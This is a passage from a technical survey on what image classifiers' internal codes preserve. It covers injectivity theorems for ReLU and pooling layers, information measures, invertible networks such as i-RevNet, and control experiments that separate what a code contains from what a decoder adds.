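Comparing the clean and adversarial reconstructions with each other is more sensitive than comparing each with its original. A decoder without random input always turns the same code into the same image, so any difference between its outputs proves that the codes differ. Identical outputs do not prove that the codes are the same, because the decoder's output may not depend on the part of the code that changed. If each reconstruction is instead found by searching for an image that matches the code, two runs on the same code can give different images, so the difference between clean and adversarial reconstructions has to be larger than the usual difference between runs to show that the codes differ.

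### What it means for early codes to be similar

In the first layers of the convolutional networks and the transformer described here, the distance between the codes of clean and adversarial images is small, at least compared with later layers. But this distance combines thousands of activations into one number, and the example with 10,000 activations shows that a 5% change can have a large effect on the next layer.

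The codes of a clean image and its adversarial version can also be similar in the sense that their inversions look alike. For ordinary adversarial examples, the inversions can still look alike in late layers, where the codes are already far apart. The distance between codes is therefore not a reliable measure of how similar their inversions look. In Inception-V3, ordinary adversarial examples and those aimed at every layer's features moved the code by similar distances, but only the ordinary ones had codes that inverted to a recognisable picture.

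In a stricter sense, two codes are similar if the rest of the network produces the same answer from either one. By this standard, the codes of a clean image and a successful adversarial example are not similar at any depth, because the network's remaining layers always turn the adversarial image's code into the wrong class. A different set of later layers may still produce the right answer from the same code, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan's probes did.

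Changing only part of the adversarial code can help locate the activations responsible for the errors. Islam and colleagues identified neurons that were important for the altered pictures but not for the clean ones, and reduced their activity without changing the rest of the network. They report 77.8% accuracy on adversarial examples after this change. The altered activity of those neurons therefore contributes to the errors, although reducing it does not restore the values they had for the clean picture. Restoring those exact values, one layer at a time, would show more directly how much each layer's change matters.

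## Theorems and networks built to be invertible

When a reconstruction fails, the layer may have lost the detail, or the method may have been unable to extract it. A mathematical proof can sometimes settle which. If two images have the same code, no method can determine from that code which image was the input. A layer that gives every image a different code is one-to-one, or injective, and has an exact inverse even if nobody knows how to compute it.

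### Counting dimensions

The layer sizes that Dosovitskiy and Brox list for AlexNet give these totals.

| Stage of AlexNet | Positions and channels | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 227 × 227 × 3 | 154,587 |
| First convolutional layer | 55 × 55 × 96 | 290,400 |
| After the first pooling | 27 × 27 × 96 | 69,984 |
| After the last pooling | 6 × 6 × 256 | 9,216 |
| First and second fully connected | | 4,096 each |
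| Logits | | 1,000 |

The first pooling layer outputs fewer numbers than the input contains, so some different pixel grids must produce the same code from that point on. The second convolutional layer expands the data again, to 186,624 numbers, but it can't separate grids that the pooling has already merged.

Nearly all of these grids look like noise, however, and an output with fewer numbers than the input can still distinguish all the photographs. Suppose every picture is a row of 100 pixels, black except for one white pixel. A unit that reduces these 100 numbers to one can still identify the picture if its weights are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, because its output is then the position of the white pixel. If its weights are all 1, it outputs the same number for every picture, so the picture can't be identified from the output.

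The pictures in this example have an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single variable describes them. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated this dimension for ImageNet from the distances between each picture and its nearest neighbours. Their estimates ranged from 26 to 43, depending on how many neighbours they used, although each picture has 150,528 pixel values. As a check, they applied the method to GAN images generated from ten free variables and got estimates of around ten.

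The estimate assumes that photographs lie on or near a smooth surface and are spread evenly within small neighbourhoods, which may not be true. Even the nearest neighbours in ImageNet are usually quite different pictures, so the method may also miss fine detail.

If the estimate is right, there are more than enough logits to identify every photograph. By a theorem of Hassler Whitney, a typical smooth function with 2d + 1 outputs is one-to-one on a smooth, bounded surface of dimension d. For d = 43, that is 87 outputs. But a classifier is not a typical function, because it is trained to give similar scores to different pictures of the same class. Having enough logits therefore doesn't guarantee that they identify every photograph.

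A layer can lose information even if it outputs as many numbers as it receives. Allakhverdov and colleagues attribute small local distortions in their reconstructions to an encoder that has equal input and output sizes but is not fully invertible.

### When a ReLU layer is one-to-one

A linear layer is one-to-one if every change to the input alters at least one filter's response. ReLU complicates this because it sets negative responses to zero, and which responses are negative depends on the input. In *Globally Injective ReLU Networks*, Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2020) proved that a layer ReLU(Wx), where each row of W is a filter, is one-to-one if and only if, for every input x, the filters with a response of zero or more span the input space. This means that any change to x must alter the response of at least one of those filters.

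Two sets of filters for inputs of two numbers illustrate the condition.

| Filters | Output for (3, −1) | Output for (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) | (3, 0, 0, 1) | (3, 0, 0, 2) |

In the first set, only the filter (1, 0) responds to these inputs, and it ignores the second number. In the second set, every filter has an opposite, so subtracting the third output from the first gives the first input number, and subtracting the fourth from the second gives the second. Four filters are not always enough, because if (1, 1) replaces (0, −1), the inputs (−3, −1) and (−3, −2) both produce (0, 0, 3, 0).

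A layer with n inputs needs at least 2n filters to be one-to-one. If no filter responds to an input x with exactly zero, at least n filters must respond positively to x, and at least n others must respond positively to −x, because negating the input reverses the sign of every response. If there are exactly 2n filters, they must form opposite pairs, apart from differences in scale. Layers with random filters need more. For large layers with independent Gaussian weights, Puthawala and colleagues proved that the layer is almost certainly one-to-one with 10.5 or more filters per input and almost certainly not with 3.3 or fewer.

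AlexNet's first layer has only 1.88 outputs per input number, so it can't be one-to-one over all possible inputs, even before pooling. VGG19's first layer has about 21 outputs per input number, but its second has only one. Yet Onoo and colleagues recovered photographs almost perfectly from much deeper layers of VGG19.

The theorem is compatible with that result because it covers every possible input. A layer that fails the condition can still be one-to-one on the inputs it receives. For example, a layer that applies ReLU directly to its inputs sets negative numbers to zero, but it loses nothing if the previous layer also ended in ReLU and so outputs no negative numbers. A whole network can therefore be one-to-one even if some of its layers, taken alone, are not.

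A one-to-one layer can also be hard to invert accurately. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of setting them to zero, so it never merges two inputs. But if the factor is 0.001, an error of 0.01 in the output becomes an error of 10 in the recovered input. Puthawala and colleagues therefore also derived a worst-case limit on how much inverting a one-to-one ReLU layer can amplify errors.

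### Recovery after pooling

Bruna, Szlam and LeCun had earlier given nearly the same condition for ReLU in *Signal Recovery from Pooling Representations* (2013). *Injectivity of ReLU-layers* (2024) reports that the two conditions agree after a small correction to the earlier one. Bruna and colleagues were mainly interested in pooling, which records how strongly a group of filters responds but not which filter responded most. They proved that enough overlapping pools can make up for this missing information.

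Suppose a picture has two pixels with brightnesses 3 and 1. A pool that outputs the larger value gives 3, which could have come from either pixel. A second pool doubles the first pixel before taking the larger value, which gives 6. We know from the first pool that neither pixel is brighter than 3, so the 6 must come from the first pixel.

Bruna and colleagues proved that, with random Gaussian filters, an input x of N numbers can be recovered from 4N pools if they use max-pooling, or from 2N − 1 if each pool outputs the square root of its summed squares. Recovery is exact, except that x and −x can't be distinguished because these pools use absolute values. Pool size doesn't affect whether recovery is possible, but it does affect how sensitive recovery is to errors.

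AlexNet is far from meeting these conditions. By this count, its first layer would need 618,348 pooled outputs, but it has only 69,984. Its filters are also trained rather than random, and it applies ReLU before pooling, a combination the theorem for random filters doesn't cover. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing them doesn't prove that AlexNet loses the information needed to reconstruct photographs.

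Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks*, got by with fewer outputs by restricting the inputs. They assume that each input is a sum of a few filters, with at most one from each pooling region. They also assume that the filters come in positive and negative pairs, so that ReLU loses nothing, and they prove that random filters are likely to have the remaining property the theorem needs. This property is that adding up the filters in such a sparse combination changes its squared length by at most a fraction δ. Putting the pooled values back into their regions and applying the filters in reverse then gives an image x′ with

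‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖ ≤ 5δ / (1 − δ) · √((1 + δ) / (1 − δ))

This is a slightly simplified form of their bound. It limits the error to 28% when δ = 0.05, but when δ = 0.15 the limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing better than returning zeros would. The bound also covers only one layer.

In a late layer of VGG-16, the measured values of δ were roughly 0.05 or less, even though trained filters resemble one another much more than random ones do. These measurements covered only a sample of combinations, but the theorem requires the property to hold for all of them.

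Gilbert and colleagues also rebuilt the activations after each of VGG-16's first four pooling stages by passing them through the next layer's filters and back. They then used a pretrained decoder to turn the rebuilt activations into images. For comparison, they gave the same decoder random activations.

| Pooling stage | Image error, rebuilt activations | Image error, random activations |
|---|---|---|
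| First | 42% | 61% |
| Second | 69% | 86% |
| Third | 33% | 65% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

The images support the theorem less than they appear to. The decoder also received the positions of the maxima within the pooling regions, and at the fourth stage it did nearly as well with random activations. The rebuilt activations had errors of 90 to 105%, while setting every activation to zero would give an error of 100%. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that the positions contain considerable information their model doesn't explain.

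### Results for transformers

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, with probability one, a standard text-generating transformer produces a different final code for every input sequence, and that this remains true after any finite number of training steps. The theorem covers text, which has a finite vocabulary. It doesn't carry over directly to image classifiers with ReLU, which can map a whole region of inputs to the same zeros.

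For vision transformers, *Randomized-MLP Regularization Improves Domain Adaptation and Interpretability in DINOv2* (2025) includes a general result from topology. If a continuous function is one-to-one on a closed and bounded set of images, its inverse on the resulting codes is also continuous. Images with sufficiently close codes must therefore be close themselves, but the result doesn't specify how close the codes must be.

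*Inverting Neural Networks* (2026) computes inputs that produce a chosen output by inverting networks block by block. The experiments include two vision transformers trained on handwritten digits. The method can't test whether a network is one-to-one, because finding one input for an output doesn't establish that no other input produces it.

### Information that can only decrease

Even when nobody can say exactly how much a layer keeps, the data-processing inequality limits how that amount can change with depth. As Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) state it in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, for any function t,

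I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information. Let X be the code at one layer, t the layers after it, and Y any property of the picture. The inequality then means that later layers can't contain more information about that property than X does. AlexNet's logits recorded whether Dosovitskiy and Brox's apple was red, green or blue, so every earlier layer must have recorded it as well.

The inequality applies to decoders too. A decoder can add plausible fur to a fox, but its output can't contain more information about the original picture than the code does.

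Measuring the information is much harder. Suppose a picture has two pixels with whole-number brightnesses from 0 to 99, and a unit outputs 100 times the first brightness plus the second. Brightnesses of 25 and 71 give 2,571, so a single number records both pixels exactly. With continuous values, one activation can hold an unlimited number of digits. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) explain in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* that the mutual information between a continuous input and a continuous activation is therefore generally infinite unless the network adds noise.

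With a finite set of pictures, the mutual information is no longer infinite, but it is hardly more useful. If all the pictures have different codes, it equals the entropy of the set, which is 12 bits for 4,096 equally likely inputs. According to *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018), the mutual information stays at that value in every layer for almost any weights if the activation function is strictly increasing, as tanh is. ReLU is not strictly increasing, so it can give different inputs the same code.

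The early experiments on the information bottleneck nevertheless found that information fell during training. Their method rounded each activation to one of a limited number of bins, and the result depended on the bin size. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the estimates approached a constant 12 bits. They conclude that the original experiments had measured how closely the codes of pictures from the same class cluster together. Saxe and colleagues repeated the original experiment and found the fall in information with tanh but not with ReLU.

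Goldfeld and colleagues made the quantity meaningful by adding a little noise to every unit. A small digit classifier made about 50 mistakes both without noise and with noise that had a standard deviation of 0.1. But the number of samples needed for a good estimate grows exponentially with the number of units, so the method can't be used on layers with thousands of activations.

### Usable information

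Xu and colleagues proposed measuring only the information that a specified set of decoders can use. For a set V of decoders that assign probabilities to images, the usable information from a code φ about an image x is

I_V(φ → x) = H_V(x) − H_V(x | φ)

Here H_V(x | φ) is the lowest average value of −log f(x | φ) that a decoder f in V can achieve, and H_V(x) is the lowest average when the decoder has no access to the code. If V contains every possible decoder, the difference H_V(x) − H_V(x | φ) is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear decoders with a fixed Gaussian error, the difference is the variance that the best linear decoder explains. The linear scores that Spiridonov and colleagues measured for nine networks are therefore a form of usable information.

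For the unit that outputs 2,571, the answer depends entirely on the decoder. The table gives the share of each pixel's variance that a decoder recovers, assuming the two brightnesses are independent and all values are equally likely.

| Decoder | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear decoder | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| Division by 100 with remainder | 100% | 100% |

The unit preserves the second pixel perfectly, but a linear decoder can recover almost nothing about it. Adding noise with a magnitude of a few dozen to the output would also remove most of the information about the second pixel while hardly affecting the first. A claim that a layer "keeps" some detail is therefore incomplete without a description of the decoder and the precision of the code.

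Usable information can increase from one layer to the next, unlike mutual information. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message, which adds no information about its content but makes it readable. Similarly, the class is easier to read from a classifier's code than from the pixels, even though the pixels already determine it.

### i-RevNet

None of these theorems establishes whether a classifier must discard information to work well. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) showed that it need not, by building *i-RevNet*, a classifier that discards nothing until its last step.

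The network splits its activations into two halves, a and b. Each block computes

a′ = S(b),  b′ = a + F(b)

and the exact inverse is

b = S⁻¹(a′),  a = b′ − F(b)

F contains three convolutions with ReLU and normalisation. It doesn't have to be invertible, because the inverse only computes F(b) again and subtracts it. For example, suppose S leaves b unchanged and F(b) = ReLU(b − 1). The halves a = 5 and b = 3 then become a′ = 3 and b′ = 7. The inverse gives b = a′ = 3, so F(b) = 2 and a = b′ − F(b) = 7 − 2 = 5.

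Where the network reduces the resolution, S replaces pooling by moving the four values in each two-by-two block into four separate channels, so the feature map has a quarter of the positions and four times the channels. In one version of i-RevNet, every layer up to the last feature map has the same number of values as the input. The other version first adds channels filled with zeros, which makes its layers wider.

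The table compares both versions with two conventional networks. The error is the share of ImageNet validation images for which the network's top prediction was wrong.

| Network | Exact inverse | Error | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet | No | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, wider layers | Yes | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, constant size | Yes | 26.7% | 29 million |

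The wider version matches ResNet-50's accuracy but has seven times as many weights. The constant-size version has about as many weights as the conventional networks and is up to two percentage points less accurate. Its inverse reproduced the validation images with a relative error of about three in a million, close to the limit of the computer's numerical precision.

i-RevNet shows that a network can classify photographs well without progressively discarding irrelevant detail. It loses detail only at the very end, when it averages its last feature map over all positions and computes the 1,000 class scores. This doesn't show that AlexNet or ResNet-50 keep the same detail, since their architectures don't guarantee it.

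i-RevNet still makes most details of a picture faint. For a typical photograph, Jacobsen and colleagues calculated how strongly the code responds to small changes in each of 150,528 perpendicular directions. The strongest 1,000 directions accounted for 80% of the squared response, and the strongest 10,000 for 97%. Changes in most other directions barely affect the code, so a small error in the code could become a large error in the picture. The exact inverse avoids this problem because it receives the exact code, but a search for a matching image would have trouble with the faint directions.

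Linear classifiers also predicted the class more accurately when fitted to deeper layers, and their accuracy rose at a similar rate in i-RevNet and ResNet. Since i-RevNet loses no information from layer to layer, its improvement can only come from rearranging that information.

Networks can also be invertible without being designed for it. *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) reports that standard ResNets were invertible after training on handwritten digits but not after training on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The paper concludes that it is hard to predict which networks will be invertible.

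### The same logits with different content

An invertible network also makes it possible to construct pre-images exactly. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) modified i-RevNet so that 1,000 entries of its final code are the logits and the other entries do not affect the predicted class. The network's error on ImageNet was 29.5%, similar to that of VGG19 and ResNet18.

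They took the logits from one picture and all the other entries from a second, and ran the network backwards. The resulting image had exactly the logits of the first picture but looked like the second. It usually looked close to natural, unlike the noise-like metamers that Feather and colleagues obtained from the late layers of ordinary networks. A gradient search showed the same effect in an ordinary ResNet-152, finding images with nearly the same logits as a picture with completely different content.

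Decoders can still recover colours and layouts from the logits of ordinary photographs, because the constructed images pair logits with content that would rarely accompany them in a photograph. A decoder given the logits of a constructed image would return something like the picture that supplied those logits.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which trains the logits only to predict the label. Once a few features predict it well, training does little to make the logits include other features that also distinguish the classes. To fix this, they train a second classifier to predict the class from the unused entries, and train the main network to make that classifier fail. This pushes information about the class out of the unused entries and into the logits. They prove that if this training succeeds completely, the logits keep all the information about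 the class, even for certain kinds of manipulated images.

Adversarial training may make this kind of invariance worse. A follow-up by Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to small changes that alter the true class but not the network's prediction. This is compatible with the more recognisable metamers of adversarially trained networks. Training a network to ignore every change below a certain size makes it less sensitive to faint patterns, but also to small changes that matter to people.

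## Controls that separate the code from the decoder

Theorems and invertible architectures establish what a layer keeps only for networks that meet their conditions. For an ordinary classifier, the evidence is a reconstructed picture, from which people tend to draw three separate conclusions at once: that training taught the network to keep what the picture shows, that the picture came from the code, and that the network uses this content to choose a class. A good test of each conclusion removes the supposed cause and checks whether the result changes.

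### Inverting an untrained network

Rebuilding a photograph from a layer of VGG19 does not show that the network has learned to preserve it. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) inverted both the trained network and a copy with random weights. They started each search from white noise and minimised the squared difference between the codes of the reconstruction and the photograph, with no image prior. The untrained network gave better reconstructions than the trained one.

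The search recovered a photograph of a monkey almost perfectly from each of the 16 convolutional and five pooling layers of the untrained network, and reconstructions from the first two fully connected layers still showed the monkey's rough outline. The search rarely recovered even outlines from the last pooling layer of the trained network. It also converged faster on the untrained network. In the last convolutional block, 100 steps on the untrained network gave a better picture than 2,000 steps on the trained one, and doubling the limit to 4,000 steps did not improve the trained network's reconstructions.

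He and colleagues chose the random weights for the main experiment by drawing several sets for each layer, inverting one reference picture with each set, and keeping the set with the smallest error. But on another picture, random weights without this selection also gave lower errors than the trained network. Both networks used average pooling instead of max-pooling, so the results may not fully apply to the standard VGG19. The paper also shows only a handful of example pictures.

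Random filters favour no particular kind of content, so a large set of them preserves some of every kind. This agrees with the theorem of Gilbert and colleagues, which relies on a property that random filters are likely to have. A recognisable photograph reconstructed from an early layer is therefore mostly evidence about the architecture, which can preserve the picture without training. It also shows that training has not destroyed the picture at that layer.

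Training made the image harder to recover from late layers. It may have removed detail from the codes, or it may only have made the search for a matching image harder, as with the ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The search converged quickly on the untrained network, which suggests that search difficulty is at least part of the explanation. Training a decoder on the untrained network's codes would help distinguish the two explanations.

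Dosovitskiy and Brox's autoencoders have AlexNet's architecture but are trained to keep everything in the image, so they show what the architecture can pass on. An untrained copy of the classifier shows what it passes on by default. A researcher could credit classification training with preserving colour, for example, only by showing that the trained classifier keeps colour better, relative to other details, than its untrained copy does.

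### DeconvNet and the positions of the maxima

Some methods produce their image partly from information that is not in the code. DeconvNet, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, projects a single activation back to the pixels. It runs an image through the classifier, picks one activation and sets all the others in that layer to zero. It then works backwards one layer at a time, applying the same filters flipped to reverse a convolution and applying ReLU again to reverse ReLU.

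Max-pooling is harder to reverse because its output does not include the position of each maximum. The program therefore records these positions, which Zeiler and Fergus call switches, during the forward pass. During reconstruction, it returns each value to its recorded position.

The toy images A and B show the effect. They share the pooled code (2, 5, 4, 0). In this example, DeconvNet keeps all four activations and uses the first maximum when two tie.

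```
            after unpooling      after the flipped filter
image A     2  0  5  0            2 -5  5  0
            0  0  0  0            0  0  0  0
            0  4  0  0           -4  4  0  0
            0  0  0  0            0  0  0  0

image B     0  0  5  0            0 -5  5  0
            2  0  0  0            2  0  0  0
            0  0  0  0            0  0  0  0
            4  0  0  0            4  0  0  0
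```

The code is the same, so the whole difference between the two outputs comes from the switches.

Switches can hold a lot of information. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the first pooling layer has 290,400 outputs, each the maximum of nine values. Recording which value was largest takes up to log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits per output, or about 115 kilobytes for the layer. The true figure is lower because the pooling regions overlap, but a compressed photograph of 224 by 224 pixels usually needs much less. The recorded positions may explain why Gilbert and colleagues' decoder did nearly as well with random activations as with real ones at one pooling stage of VGG-16.

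Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge that the output resembles a piece of the original picture because the switches are specific to that picture. They also checked their visualisations without relying on the switches, by covering parts of the input with a grey square. When the square hid the region that the visualisation showed, the activity in that channel dropped sharply. This is good evidence that DeconvNet finds the right region, at least in their three examples, but much weaker evidence about the detail drawn inside it.

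Later critics questioned how much these pictures depend on what the network has learned. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), Nie, Zhang and Patel argued mathematically that DeconvNet and the closely related guided backpropagation partly recover the input image regardless of the network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer, and also trained networks on shuffled labels. Some visualisations, including those from guided backpropagation, still looked much the same.

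He and colleagues' search recovered sharp pictures from a network with random weights. These show that the untrained network's code contains the photograph, because the search used only the code and the network's weights. A sharp picture from DeconvNet doesn't show this, because it can come from the switches and so may look the same whatever the code contains. DeconvNet therefore needs a control that keeps the code but uses the switches of a different picture.

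### Shuffled codes

A decoder can add detail that is missing from the code, as when Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder produced colour from grey HOG descriptors. To measure how much it adds, researchers can give it a code that was not computed from the picture, score the output against the picture, and compare that score with the one from the correct code. If the score barely falls, most of the match between output and picture came from the decoder.

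The best-documented failure comes from brain research. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) re-examined two methods for reconstructing the photograph a person was viewing from a brain scan. In both methods, a linear model predicts features of the photograph from the scan, including features that CLIP computes from written descriptions. A diffusion model then generates a picture from those features. The scan corresponds to the code, and the two models together correspond to the decoder.

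On the dataset they were developed for, both methods produced pictures with the right kind of content, and one also got most of the layout right. Shirakawa and colleagues then shuffled the values of each voxel, a small volume of the brain, independently across the test scans, much as Dosovitskiy and Brox drew each activation of a random code independently. This shuffling breaks any link between a scan and its photograph. One method's published procedure generates five pictures and keeps the one most similar to the photograph. With this selection, the shuffled scans still gave convincing pictures.

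The dataset explains much of this. It has 30,000 scans per person, but the photographs fall into only about 40 groups, each of which a single word such as "giraffe" or "tennis" describes. The test photographs belong to the same groups as the training photographs. The linear model can output only weighted sums of the features y₁, …, y_N of its training photographs:

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

With so few groups, the decoder's predictions stay close to those in its training data, even for a meaningless scan, and the diffusion model turns them into sharp pictures. Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse". Selecting the best of several attempts then raises the success rate. A decoder that picked one of 40 equally common groups at random would be right 2.5% of the time with one attempt and 12% of the time with the best of five.

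Two further tests support this explanation. The researchers compared each predicted CLIP feature vector with the true vector for the test photograph and with the vectors for 8,859 training photographs. The true vector was almost never the closest. They also removed one group at a time from the training data, and in every case the predictions for the removed group often failed to match it.

The usual score in this field had hidden the problem. It counts how often the output is closer to the right picture than to another test picture. Suppose there are k equally common categories, and a decoder wins a share q of the comparisons between categories but can only guess within a category. Its score is

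0.5 / k + (1 − 1/k) · q

With q = 1, the score is 75% for two categories and almost 99% for 40. For ImageNet's 1,000 categories it would be 99.95%, even though the decoder had no information about the picture except its category.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, describe the general problem with a ratio:

P(convincing | content came from the signal) / P(convincing | content did not)

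In their illustration, 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90% of invented ones, a ratio of 1.06, so realism is almost no evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. If the test is instead to identify the right picture among 100 candidates that are hard enough to tell apart, genuine reconstructions might pass 90% of the time and invented ones 1%, a ratio of 90. To estimate how often invented reconstructions pass, researchers have to run their whole procedure, including any selection of the best output, on signals that contain no information. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, similarly recommends a control without a signal. It explains that as the brain's contribution shrinks, the output approaches the generator's typical picture of the inferred class.

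For image classifiers, a particularly useful control is to swap the codes of two pictures from the same class, because the decoder then still receives the right class. Let V_class be the variance among pictures of one class, and V_code the average variance among those that also share a code. A decoder that samples perfectly has an expected squared error of 2 · V_code with the right code and 2 · V_class with the swapped one. Therefore

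1 − (error with right code) / (error with swapped code) = 1 − V_code / V_class

is the share of the variation within a class that the code determines. If the two errors are 30 and 50, the share is 40%. A perfect squared-error decoder has errors of V_code and 2 · V_class − V_code, so the same numbers would give V_class = 40 and a share of 25%. Real decoders are imperfect, so either figure is only a guide, but equal errors would mean that the decoder had recovered nothing beyond the class.

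### Re-encoding, unfamiliar pictures and stronger priors

Re-encoding a reconstruction can show that it is not a pre-image, but matching codes are less informative, especially when the method was designed to make them match. Kamitani and Shirakawa report an example from their group's reanalysis of another brain study. Pictures generated from decoded CLIP features looked substantially different from the originals, and their pixel correlation with the originals was near chance. They still won about 75% of the pairwise comparisons in CLIP's own feature space. Comparing the pictures in pixels, or in the features of an unrelated network, would reveal such a failure.

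Pictures unlike the training data also test the decoder, because it can't fill in their details from images it was trained on. Shirakawa and colleagues applied both brain-scan methods to a second dataset, whose test pictures come from categories absent from the training data. The outputs still looked realistic but resembled the originals much less. For a simple geometric shape, the methods produced realistic pictures of something else. An older method, which searches for an image whose VGG19 features match those predicted from the scan, gave faithful results on both datasets.

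Shirakawa and colleagues also describe an early success that a prior could hardly explain. Miyawaki and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at 400 random black-and-white patterns of 10 by 10 squares, and used the scans to train separate decoders for different parts of the visual field. Combining these decoders let them reconstruct crosses and letters, even though they had trained only on random patterns and only on 400 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible ones.

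By the same reasoning, Teterwak and colleagues' reconstructions of handwritten digits are more persuasive than a good reconstruction of a dog, because their generator was trained only on ImageNet. Failures on unfamiliar pictures, such as the sideways animals they tested, are harder to interpret because either the classifier or the generator could be responsible.

Researchers can also vary the prior while keeping the code fixed. Shirakawa and colleagues inverted VGG19 layer by layer with three methods and judged by eye how far into the network the reconstructions remained reasonably accurate.

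| Image prior | Deepest layer with reasonable recovery, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| None beyond direct optimisation of the pixels | About 11th |
| Untrained generator | 13th |
| Generator trained on natural images | 15th |

The depth at which a picture seems to disappear therefore depends on the prior as well as what the layers encode. An untrained generator has no knowledge of objects, so the gain from the 11th layer to the 13th is good evidence that the 13th layer's code contains the missing content. The gain from the 13th to the 15th is ambiguous, because the trained generator may have extracted more from the code or may have added plausible content. Swapping codes between similar pictures would help to show which happened.

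### Inversion with the input's own activation pattern

Shu argues that matching a code is the wrong goal for inversion, because too many images match. In a test on ResNet18, searches from three starting points produced images whose codes had an average cosine similarity of 0.958 with the target. The images had a similarity of only 0.035 with the originals and 0.101 with one another.

Shu's alternative, source-grounded inversion, takes into account how the network computed the code. The program runs the original picture through the network and stores the derivatives of each selected layer with respect to the one before it. It then works back from the chosen layer. If u is the state of the upper layer, C its number of channels and J the matrix of derivatives, the estimate y of the lower layer's activations is

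y₀ = G · Jᵀ(u / C)

y = y₀ + D · Jᵀ(u − J y₀)

The product with Jᵀ is ordinary backpropagation, which follows the right connections but gives something like a gradient. The matrix G converts this into an estimate of the activations. The second line carries the estimate forward through J, compares the result with the upper layer, and uses the matrix D to correct part of the mismatch. Shu fits G and D once by regularised least squares, typically on 4,096 photographs, and can then invert any new picture without a search.

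On 1,024 ImageNet pictures, the outputs had an average cosine similarity with the originals of 0.938 for ResNet18, 0.845 for ConvNeXt-B, 0.702 for the transformer ViT-B/32 and 0.504 for Swin-T. The method took 0.14 seconds per picture on ResNet18, compared with 24 seconds for the search.

J also comes from the original picture, so these similarities do not show that the code contains the picture. In a network with ReLU and max-pooling, J depends on which units are active and where the maxima are. The method receives this information for both early and late layers. In the toy network, Jᵀ(2, 5, 4, 0) gives exactly the different DeconvNet outputs for images A and B.

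*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026), a later paper by the same researcher, gives an even simpler example, a layer that outputs only the length of its input vector. For the input (3, 4), the output is 5 and the derivatives are (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the derivatives by 5 returns (3, 4). The input (4, 3) also has length 5, and the same procedure returns (4, 3). The output contains no information about the vector's direction, so the derivatives must have supplied it.

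In controls on real networks, Shu measured this effect by combining the code of picture A with the derivatives from picture B. On ResNet18, the output had a similarity of 0.939 with B and 0.034 with A, so nearly everything recognisable in it came from B's activation pattern. The code had more influence in ViT-B/32, where the output had a similarity of 0.25 with A and 0.10 with B.

A code of zeros always gave an output of zeros, so the method does not add a fixed picture to every result. This was guaranteed, because the formulas have no constant term. A more informative test is to invert different channels of the same picture. The outputs had an average similarity of 0.50 with one another on ResNet18 and 0.10 on Swin-T, so the choice of feature affects the result. The fitted matrices are also specific to one trained network. Using them on another ResNet18 with different weights reduced the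 similarity with the original to about zero.

Shu presents the method as a way to show what a feature responds to in one particular input, not as a way to reconstruct a picture from a compressed code. For that purpose, it is legitimate to use the input's activation pattern. The result of the swap experiment is therefore expected, but it also means that a sharp output from a late layer is not evidence that the layer has kept the detail.

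### Present but unused

A perfect reconstruction from the code alone would show only that the code contains the information. Suppose a layer has two activations, one for the shape of an animal and one for the brightness of the background, and the class score is three times the first. A decoder can recover the brightness exactly, but changing the second activation has no effect on the score. Jacobsen and colleagues designed their modified i-RevNet so that most entries of the final code have no influence on the class.

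An ordinary network can also hold image information that does not affect its decision. ViT-B/32 computes its class scores from the class token alone. Shu reconstructed pictures from the patch tokens at a layer near the output, but setting any one of the 49 patch tokens there to zero did not affect the decision. At an earlier layer, where the class token could still collect information from the patches, setting an important patch to zero reduced the network's preference for its chosen class.

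To test more generally which features affect decisions, Shu used bird photographs and three networks (ResNet18, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/32). At four depths in each network, Shu ranked the channels by multiplying their activations by the gradient of the margin, which is the difference between the scores of the predicted class and the runner-up. Shu then replaced the activations of the top 1, 4, 8 or 16 channels with average values and measured how far the margin fell. In all 48 combinations of network, depth and number of channels, replacing the top channels reduced the margin more than replacing matched random channels did.

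This is good evidence that the selected channels influence the decision, although there were only 16 photographs per network. The perfect count is less surprising than it seems, because the channels were ranked by their estimated effect on the margin. Neither the ranking nor the intervention used the reconstructions, which show what the selected channels respond to. The evidence that the network uses these channels comes entirely from changing the activations.

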